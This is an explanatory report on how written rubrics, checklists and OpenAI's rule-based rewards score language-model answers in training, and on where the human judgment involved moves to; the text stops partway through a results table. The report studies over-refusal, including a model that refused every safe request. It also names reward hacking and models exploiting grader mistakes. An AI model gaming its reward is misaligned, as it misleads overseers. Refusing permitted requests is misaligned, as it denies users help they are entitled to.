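# Written rubrics and rule-based rewards in language-model training: do they reduce reliance on human judgment or move it?

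## What are written criteria meant to replace?

A large language model first learns to predict text, which alone does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore train it further by scoring its answers and shifting it towards the kind that score well. In the method that became standard in 2022, the scores come indirectly from people, who compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. At the end of 2022 developers began to replace part of that human work with written criteria, and the practice spread in 2024 and 2025. A criterion is a short statement, such as "the answer tells the parent when to see a doctor", which a second language model checks against each answer. Papers call this second model a judge, a verifier or a grader (this report uses "grader"), and they call a set of criteria a rubric.

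### How a model learns from human preferences

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

Prompts are the questions and instructions that users type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, for each prompt in a larger set, a labeller ranked between four and nine sampled outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. A ranking or rating of this kind is called a preference label when it is used as training data.

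People cannot rank every output that a model produces during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI trained another network, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would say. It takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the labels under the following assumption:

$$P(\text{labeller prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

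If the reward model scores A one point above B, it predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. For a two-point gap, it predicts 88%.

The last step is optimisation. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from the starting model to raise its score. No labeller looks at these answers before the algorithm uses them to update the model. The score reflects human judgment only through rankings of earlier outputs, and it is a single number with no reasons given.

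### What is wrong with preference labels

Human labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test but agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Better labellers might not have helped, since the researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Newer datasets raise agreement by collecting more judgments per item and filtering them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected three to five independent judgments per item, kept the three closest to each other, and discarded items where even those three diverged widely. Agreement among the remaining judgments was very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because the contested items had been removed.

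Taste is a separate problem because it biases judgments in a consistent direction. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training collection. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. This figure doesn't cleanly measure a human bias toward lists, because some of the lists presumably improved the answer, and Wang and colleagues describe the collection as a mixture of human and machine labels. The preference for longer answers may also be weaker than commonly believed. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

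The larger problem is that a reward model can turn a faint pattern in its training data into a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a reward model favoured them (+0.36). Such biases are hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, and some models whose makers had curated the data against verbosity had the opposite bias, preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. Earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that annotators also reward answers that match the user's existing beliefs, so a model optimised against their labels can learn to please people without becoming more correct.

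Human labels are also expensive. More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains some 40,000 comparisons. Labels can also become outdated. If a company changes its policy on how a chatbot should respond to talk of self-harm, for example, the old labels still reflect the old policy, and the company has to collect new ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give this as a main reason for looking beyond labels at OpenAI. They also describe annotators who favoured answers to self-harm prompts that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. The instructions didn't cover this, so the annotators relied on their own experience.

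### Labellers already had rules

The labellers in that last example were already working from written criteria, which the contrast between "human labels" and "written criteria" tends to hide. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT defined helpful, truthful and harmless behaviour, gave examples of each, and explained how to trade one against another. They ended with "use your best judgment". The instructions changed during the project, so that labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A preference label from that project therefore combined OpenAI's decision about priorities with a labeller's interpretation of that decision.

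The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are closer still to a modern rubric. They have annotators rate each answer on five scales and tick yes-or-no boxes such as "Key information is missing". OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* describes weekly meetings with ChatGPT's human reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presents the company's rules for model behaviour as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who produce human feedback.

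Mu and colleagues write that, to prepare safety annotators, researchers must draw up a list of rules specific enough that different people reach the same verdict, usually with worked examples. Such a document is also very nearly a prompt for a language model. The step from labels to criteria is therefore smaller than it sounds in one respect, because the rules stay, but it removes the person who read them, looked at an actual answer, and handled cases the rules didn't cover.

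Language models used in place of human judges have their own biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked commercial language models to choose between answers without a rubric, the models preferred the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### One question, three kinds of human input

Suppose a parent asks a model in training, "My child has a temperature of 39 °C. What should I do?" The model produces two answers. Answer A is long, warm and neatly formatted. Answer B is shorter and says which symptoms mean the child needs urgent care.

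As a preference label, the human input is a single verdict: B is better than A. The labeller may have thought about danger, tone and length before reaching it, but a standard reward model learns only from the outcome. (In some projects there would be no verdict at all. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines tell annotators to flag requests for medical advice and leave them unrated.)

With a shared rule, a person writes one sentence to cover all medical questions, such as "The answer does not offer a diagnosis, though general information about illness is acceptable." That person never sees the fever question. The rule will flag an answer that diagnoses an ear infection, but it won't separate A from B if neither offers a diagnosis.

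A per-prompt rubric belongs to this question alone. Here is an invented one with four criteria, using the importance labels from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

1. Essential: the answer lists signs that call for urgent medical care, such as trouble breathing or a child who is hard to wake.
2. Important: the answer says to set the dose of any fever medicine by the child's weight.
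3. Optional: the answer suggests offering fluids often.
4. Pitfall: the answer does not mention aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

Someone had to choose these four points about fever, word them, and decide which matter most, which is more work than one click. But the rubric can then score every answer the model ever gives to this prompt, and the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to a prompt at a time. The rubric's writer need not be a doctor, or even a person. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics from a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model. The human input then moves back another step, to whoever supplied or chose the reference.

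### From 23 rules to a rubric for every prompt

DeepMind took an early step toward written criteria in September 2022 with a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good conduct into 23 rules. One rule banned financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. They showed each participant one rule, asked them to try to make the chatbot break it, and then asked whether it had. They trained a reward model to predict these answers. Although the rules were explicit, people still had to judge whether the chatbot had broken them. Glaese and colleagues also stressed that the list needed a good deal of expansion before real-world use.

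Three months later, Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model compares two answers to a harmful prompt and picks the better one according to a written principle. Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and trained the reward model on both kinds of label. The "constitution" consisted of around ten principles, which the researchers acknowledge choosing in a fairly ad hoc way.

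Principles like "choose the less harmful response" leave much of the judgment to the model that applies them. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, used narrower statements, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology, and fed the grader's verdicts directly into the reward. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the technique since GPT-4's launch in 2023.

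In 2025 the criteria became specific to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics of 7 to 20 items each for medical and scientific questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a language model to write yes-or-no requirements for 130,000 user instructions, with no human annotation.

By 2026 there was enough of this work to survey. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, order the methods from fixed constitutions, which apply to every prompt, to rubrics written for one prompt, and then to rubrics that change as the trained model improves. They find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four major Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4). DeepSeek uses them for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers use them for chat and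 role-play, where the criteria include creativity and expressiveness. Shan and Shao warn that companies only partly document these practices, so it is hard to tell how much of the training depends on them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, also describe a progression, in which rubrics were first used to test models and later to train them. They expect models to write more and more of the criteria themselves.

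### Fewer decisions, better ones, or the same ones elsewhere?

Developers present written criteria as a way to need less human input, and a training run can now use far fewer preference labels. But label counts don't include the judgment that has moved into writing and applying the criteria. Someone still chooses what to include, how to phrase it, how much each item counts, which model does the grading, and when the result is good enough. These decisions can be expensive and easy to overlook. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" partly to make the point that a developer always picks some set of principles, even if it keeps them hidden.

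Written criteria may change human decisions in three ways. People may make fewer decisions in total, counting those involved in writing and checking the criteria. They may make better ones, meaning that experts agree on them more and the trained model behaves more as intended. Or they may make much the same decisions earlier, when mistakes take a different form. More than one of these could be true at once, and the answer could differ between a refusal policy and a question about fever. OpenAI cautions that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight, and it suggests combining the two.

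Mistakes in a criteria-based score come in three types, and the fever rubric can produce all of them.

A **coverage error** occurs when the criteria omit something that matters. None of the four criteria concerns the child's age, so an answer can earn full marks without mentioning it. Yet a baby a few weeks old with a fever needs a doctor straight away, whatever the other symptoms.

A criterion has a **wording error** when applying it as written credits or rejects something its author did not intend. The fourth criterion requires that the answer not mention aspirin. An answer that warns "never give a child aspirin" fails it, even though the author would have wanted that warning.

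A **grading error** is a wrong verdict on a criterion whose meaning is clear. If an answer recommends one fixed dose for all children and the grader marks the second criterion as met, the mistake is in the grading rather than the rubric.

These errors can be hard to tell apart, especially the last two, because people disagree about how clear a sentence is. A practical test is to show the verdict to the person who wrote the criterion. If they say the grader misread a plain sentence, it is a grading error. If they concede that the grader read the sentence correctly but wish they had worded it differently, it is a wording error. If every verdict is right but the top-scoring answer is still bad, the most likely explanation is that the list is missing a criterion.

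Shan and Shao draw a related distinction between ambiguous and underspecified criteria. They treat both as causes of reward hacking, in which a trained model raises its score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. The remedy also depends on the type of error. A more capable grader should make fewer grading errors, but it cannot supply the missing question about the child's age, and it may enforce the ban on the word "aspirin" more strictly than a careless grader would.

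## How do rule-based rewards turn a written policy into a training signal?

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (RBRs) score how a chatbot handles sensitive messages, such as those asking for malware or discussing suicide. Mu and colleagues turn the kind of document that a company would otherwise give its labellers into a number that reinforcement learning can increase.

### From a policy to yes-or-no criteria

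The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should respond to each category. The paper's simplified example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Someone who asks for malware should get a "hard refusal", which contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks of ending their life should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their distress and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. Acceptable requests should get a full answer, even when they sound alarming, like a question about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

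Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than when given both policies and asked for an overall rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier form of the method, in which GPT-4 picked one option from a multiple-choice list. One published list ran from A to R, and option A alone combined an apology beginning with "I", a statement of inability, a ban on the word "we", and a ban on mentioning reasons, safety, laws or policies. For the 2024 version, the researchers wrote 21 separate yes-or-no criteria, called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Uses language that is threatening".

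Whether a "yes" counts in an answer's favor depends on the type of response. A soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. The researchers therefore wrote rules for each response type that sort answers into five classes according to which criteria they meet. The best class is "ideal", followed by answers with small faults of style, unacceptable answers (an insulting refusal, for example), answers that don't follow from the conversation, and answers that contain disallowed content.

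Each request must be assigned a response type before the rules can be applied. OpenAI used an automated moderation model to do this for about 6,700 safety prompts. Human labellers agreed with the model on 96% of the prompts it marked for a soft refusal and 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal, but only 85% of those it marked as safe to answer. When the model assigns the wrong type, the reward will favour the wrong kind of answer even if the grader judges every criterion correctly.

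### From criteria to a number

For each criterion, the grader receives the conversation, a description of what to look for, a few worked examples and an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no". A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so the researchers can use the probability of "yes" rather than just the grader's reply. These probabilities become the inputs, or features, of the reward. Five more features give the probability that the answer belongs to each class. The researchers calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant criteria and rescaling the results. The reward has 20 features in total for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that the model should answer.

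The reward itself is a weighted sum, added to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *φᵢ* is the *i*-th feature and *wᵢ* is its weight. *R*<sub>rm</sub> comes from a reward model that OpenAI trained on human preference labels for helpfulness alone, with no unsafe requests in the data. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, that model's scores did not separate perfect refusals from badly phrased ones, or even from answers that supplied the forbidden content.

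To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write examples of better and worse answers. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer that complies with the request. The grader and other automated filters check that each answer has the intended traits. The rules already determine how these kinds of answers rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand.

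The fitting procedure then looks for weights that put the answers in the right order. It minimises a quantity called the hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

*D* is the set of comparisons, and *y<sub>a</sub>* is the answer that should rank higher. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other, and otherwise it adds the shortfall. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough.

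### A rude refusal and a polite one

Suppose a user asks for malware and the model produces two refusals, one of which also tells the user that the request is reprehensible. The helpfulness reward model happens to prefer the rude one, 1.2 to 1.0. The RBR has two criteria, with a weight of +0.5 for an apology and −1.5 for judgmental language. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judgmental refusal | Good refusal |
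|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability of an apology | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Contribution at weight +0.5 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Contribution at weight −1.5 | −1.425 | −0.075 |
| Total reward | 0.225 | 1.375 |

The good refusal now scores higher than the other response, by 1.15 points. The pair's hinge loss is max(0, 1 + 0.225 − 1.375), which is zero, so the pair no longer affects the weights. Without the RBR, the loss would have been 1.2. If the weight for judgmental language were −1.0, the good refusal would still score higher, but only by 0.7, and the remaining loss of 0.3 would push the fitting procedure towards a heavier penalty.

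The apology makes no difference here because both answers contain one. The criterion for judgmental language would also make no difference if the grader couldn't detect such language and gave both answers a probability of 0.5. Both would then get the same penalty, and the rude refusal would still score higher whatever the criterion's weight.

The training signal therefore depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. To test it, the researchers labelled 518 synthetic answers by hand, marking each criterion as true or false. They then revised the grader's prompts repeatedly, checking its mistakes between revisions. The largest grader, similar in size to GPT-4, reached an average accuracy of 94%. Three smaller ones reached 75%, 68% and 44%, the last of which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The 94% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same answers to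 improve the prompts.

Accuracy also varied by criterion. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 83% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request. Full compliance requires a "complete and accurate" response, so a grader has to know something about the subject to judge it. Weak graders caused most of their ranking errors on safe requests. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on prompts that the model should answer, compared with 5% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the largest grader, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%.

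### Did it work better than human safety labels?

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The helpful-only model was trained without safety data. For the human-label model, annotators with several months' experience of the policies rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added these ratings to the reward model's training data. The third model was trained with the rule-based reward. Members of the research team then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

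| Trained model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

"Not unsafe" is the share of answers without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares. It is high only when both are high. The three models scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

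The RBR model had the best F1, but the human-label model was safer. It gave no unsafe answers in this test, while 2.7% of the RBR model's answers were unsafe. However, the RBR model refused 3% of safe requests, compared with 15% for the human-label model. F1 weights the two kinds of failure equally, which is a human decision. A developer who thought a percentage point of unsafe answers was five times as bad as a point of needless refusals would prefer the human-label model. The RBR model's F1 lead over the helpful-only model is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so chance could explain it.

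The evaluators knew the policies extremely well, so their verdicts measure how closely each model followed OpenAI's example policy, not whether users would have liked the answers or whether the policy was good. The paper's internal automated test used the same criteria and grader as the training, so a model that had learned to exploit a mistake by the grader could get credit for it again, even though the prompts were new.

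Some outside evidence shows the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal, though the gap in over-refusal is much smaller than in the team's own evaluation. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 classified 95.2% of the RBR model's answers as safe, compared with 98.8% for the human-label model and 85.7% for the helpful-only model. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the RBR model answered 99.5% and the human-label model 95.5%.

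### How much human labelling did the RBR save?

The human-label model used more than 23,000 ratings, covering four answers to each of about 5,900 training prompts. The RBR used 518 hand-labelled answers. To test human ratings at that scale, the researchers also trained a medium-sized model with the human safety data cut to 518 answers. Its F1 was 81.5, compared with 85.7 with the full human data and 94.1 with the RBR.

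The paper's detailed results don't support its description of the model trained on 518 ratings as slightly worse than the other two on both safety and over-refusal. The column headings for the two measures appear to be swapped in the relevant rows. If so, this model was as safe as the RBR model (94.9% against 94.5%) but much more prone to refuse safe requests (it avoided over-refusal 71.5% of the time, against 93.7%). It refused in the ideal style only 1.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the RBR model and 93.8% for the model trained on the full human data.

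The comparison is loose, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge, because different people labelled the two datasets. It also favours the RBR, which had more than 23,000 synthetic answers to learn from and a set of rules that already described the policy. The result supports the claim that 518 labels are more useful when someone has written detailed criteria first.

The two kinds of label also take different amounts of work. A rating is one number, but each of the 518 answers needed a yes-or-no judgment on every relevant criterion. If the researchers checked all the criteria they used for each response type, they made about 7,600 of these judgments. The RBR cut the number of labelled answers by 98%, but by this rough count it cut the number of judgments by only about two-thirds. Each judgment was probably quicker than a rating, since it takes less thought to spot an apology than to assess a whole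 answer.

### Two failures that began in the instructions

The case for RBRs rests partly on failures in human labeling. In one instance, a gap in the written instructions led annotators to prefer answers that gave a US suicide hotline. A written criterion can have a similar gap, or overcorrect for one. The RBR's rules for soft refusals treat any answer that provides resources, such as web links, as less than ideal. As worded, they would mark down both an answer with a US phone number and one that linked to an international directory of helplines.

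In the other, more dramatic failure, the first model that OpenAI trained on the human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set, and so earned a "perfect" score for safety. The researchers traced this to the mix of examples. They had asked annotators to collect diverse answers to each prompt but hadn't said how many safe prompts should include a refusal to be rated as a bad answer, and only a third did. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a refusal almost as highly as a helpful reply.

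This would have happened even if every rating had been correct. Safety data caused the problem despite making up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human-label model in the comparison above includes this fix. It still refused 15% of safe requests, so the RBR's advantage may be partly because the human labelling started badly.

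An RBR avoids this problem because it scores each answer as the model produces it. If the model refuses a safe request during training, the RBR penalises that refusal directly, without relying on a reward model to infer the rule from a balanced set of examples. Someone still has to write the rule that safe requests should be answered. The practical advantage is that a researcher can fix a criterion by rewording it and rerunning the grader on everything at once, instead of collecting new labels.

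### What people still decided

Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and agreed on the two policies, and they put the design of those policies outside the scope of the paper. Their method begins after the most contestable decisions. The people involved still had to do all of the following:

1. Decide which requests count as unsafe, and whether each category deserves a hard refusal, a soft refusal or an answer.
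2. Choose the criteria, word them, and write the grader's prompts and examples.
3. Decide which combinations of criteria make an answer ideal, tolerable or unacceptable.
4. Label the 518 answers, and judge when the grader was accurate enough.
5. Pick the grader. The team used a model trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at identifying disallowed content.
6. Specify which faults the synthetic answers should have, and how to filter them.
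7. Select the training prompts and set the proportions. More refusal prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. The default mix produced poor soft refusals, which improved when the researchers included more prompts of that kind.
8. Choose the reward model to combine with the RBR, the form of the combined reward, and whether to fit the weights or set them by hand. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal, though some also made the model safer.
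9. Sort 1,338 test prompts into policy categories, choose the measures of success, and decide when to stop.

Annotators also supplied the preference labels behind the helpfulness score, and these were by far the largest body of human judgment in the system. The human safety labels the RBR replaced were about 1% of the reward model's data and 3% of the example answers the language model learned to imitate. The RBR removed most of the labelling from one part of training and did not change the labelling elsewhere.

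### When the policy itself changed

In 2024 OpenAI said it had extended its use of RBRs to GPT-4o mini, a small model released that year, and planned to use them in future models. A year later the company revised its view of what makes a good refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training for GPT-5, which rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can. The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets very little.

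Under the example policy for RBRs, an ideal hard refusal contained only an apology and a statement of inability to comply. A model that added "However, you might find this information useful" broke a requirement. Yuan and colleagues rate the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, and a bare refusal gets a 1. They want the model to explain itself briefly and offer a safe alternative. In their view, refusing outright suited early models such as the 2023 GPT-4, but newer models can handle the same requests with more nuance.

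A perfectly accurate grader would not have flagged this problem, because the policy called for bare refusals. OpenAI asked outside reviewers who had never seen the policy to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The reviewers found the newer style more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older style in 30%. They judged 90% of the newer model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older model's.

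OpenAI has also come to rely less on splitting policies into small questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models now learn the safety policies directly, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner takes a policy as input and applies it to content in live products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. The company adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of Safety Reasoner, which works from the policy text.

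People still decide what goes into the policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have written parts of the company's public rules for model behaviour, and that staff from several departments approve changes. It argues that this work would still be needed with a more intelligent model, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

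### Where explicit rules run out

Mu and colleagues chose a task that suits their method, because a rule about whether a refusal contains an apology is easy to state and check. The qualities of a good essay are harder to define and check. For tasks like essay writing, they suggest using an RBR to enforce simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preference labels to cover qualities like overall coherence. OpenAI has since moved its own rules in a similar direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, it asks models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, which is hard to express as a list of yes-or-no criteria.

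Mu and colleagues also acknowledge the loss of human oversight as a limit. A grader may be biased, and the trained model may learn and exaggerate its biases, so they advise developers to test their RBRs for accuracy and bias. In their own set-up, the RBR's grader helped to filter the synthetic answers, supplied the reward during training and scored the internal tests, so a consistent misreading of one criterion could have passed through all three stages. The researchers had two good chances to catch such an error, when they labelled the 518 answers and when they compared the finished models by eye.

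## How do per-prompt rubrics and checklists produce a reward?

OpenAI could use the same criteria on thousands of prompts because refusals are much alike. In medicine, a good answer about a child's fever and one about kidney stones share almost nothing that a grader could check, apart from broad qualities like accuracy. Per-prompt rubrics give each prompt its own list of criteria, but a person or a model then has to write tens of thousands of lists, and each list has to yield a single number.

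### From a reference answer to a score

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, gathered about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers from public datasets. They gave each question and its reference answer to an OpenAI language model (GPT-4o or o3-mini), which wrote the rubric. The rubrics average only 7.5 criteria each, but the medical set alone has about 155,000, more than three times as many as physicians wrote for HealthBench.

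One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric turns this into seven criteria. The two essential ones are that the answer applies the right formula and that it recommends about 150 milliequivalents. Others cover the reasoning behind a partial correction and the steps of the calculation.

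With a shared criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate", the grader has to work out the correct dose itself. A per-prompt rubric includes the dose, so a grader that knows little medicine can still check it. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that a non-expert reader should never need to look anything up. But a mistake in the reference answer can carry over into the rubric, and the grader would then mark correct answers as wrong.

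For each criterion, the grader decides whether the answer meets it (1) or not (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *k* is the number of criteria, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the grader's verdict on criterion *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps a prompt with 20 criteria from having a higher maximum reward than one with seven. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known answer, the formula reduces to the automatic checking that developers already use to train models on mathematics.

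The model that Gunjal and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, graded them. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

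If *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive, the algorithm makes answer *i* more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. When all 16 answers meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score, so the model learns nothing from it. The model learns only from criteria on which its answers differ, and the weights determine how much each difference counts.

### A ranking that depends on one weight

The rubric writer labeled each criterion, and the researchers turned the labels into numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. The fever rubric from earlier has one criterion of each kind. Suppose one answer to the parent is good except that it doesn't explain how to set the dose of a fever medicine, and another explains the dose but suggests aspirin.

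| Criterion | Weight | Answer without the dose | Answer suggesting aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: lists signs that need urgent care | 1.0 | met | met |
| Important: sets the dose by the child's weight | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Optional: suggests fluids | 0.3 | met | met |
| Pitfall: does not mention aspirin | 0.8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75 | 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71 |

The safer answer scores higher. If the pitfall weight were 0.6, the answer suggesting aspirin would score higher, 0.77 to 0.73, even with the same criteria and grader verdicts. Both answers meet the essential and optional criteria, so the ranking depends only on whether the pitfall or the important criterion has the larger weight.

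Gunjal and colleagues describe their weights as a simple default scheme. A later version of their paper sets the pitfall weight at 0.9, which would widen the safer answer's lead to 0.76 against 0.69. The model that wrote the rubrics also supplied weights, under instructions to give important criteria a 3 or 4 and pitfalls a penalty of 1 or 2. On that scale, the answer suggesting aspirin would rank first. The researchers instead used their four default weights to set the trade-offs in some 40,000 rubrics.

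A weight can also have the wrong sign. According to Gunjal and colleagues, pitfall criteria are phrased positively, so that meeting one raises the score. "The answer does not mention aspirin" fits that description. But the pitfall in their bicarbonate rubric, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", describes a bad answer and has a weight of −1. If the training code gave this criterion the default weight of +0.8, it would reward the model for leaving out the warning.

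A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for a serious fault. An answer that lists the urgent signs and avoids aspirin, but leaves out the dose and the fluids, scores 0.64, less than the answer that suggests aspirin. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a project, Rubicon, that tried other ways of combining criteria. One was a veto, under which failing a critical criterion cancels the credit for everything else. Another gave diminishing returns for doing very well on a single criterion. A veto would cancel the credit for the answer that suggests aspirin, but someone would have to decide which criteria are critical.

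Most later work still adds up the scores for each criterion but replaces yes-or-no verdicts with partial credit. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search the web and write long research reports, lets a grader award 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on the same kind of task, uses a scale from 0 to 4 and adds separate rewards for format, citations and use of the search tool. Partial credit suits a criterion like "explains why only a partial correction is safe", which an answer can partly meet, but it leaves more to the grader's discretion than a yes or no.

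In the original formula, a criterion's weight represents its importance and also sets its influence on training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles, because an important criterion can be useless for training at a given moment if the model always meets it or never does. The method keeps the human weights for judging the finished model, but shifts the training reward towards criteria the model can currently learn from.

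### Handing the weighing back to the grader

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the whole rubric and returns one score from 1 to 10 without judging each item separately. They told the grader to "consider all rubrics holistically".

For comparison, they trained the same model with three simpler rewards. In plain overall scoring, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. In reference scoring, it rated the answer against the reference answer. The generic rubric applied the same four statements to every question. The table gives scores from the first version of the paper on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The ranges show how scores varied with the model that wrote the rubrics.

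| Reward used in training | HealthBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain overall score | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall score, with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Generic rubric, weighted sum | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Per-prompt rubric, weighted sum | 25.6–29.8 | 30.3–33.3 |
| Per-prompt rubric, one overall score | 31.1–31.9 | 36.6–38.6 |

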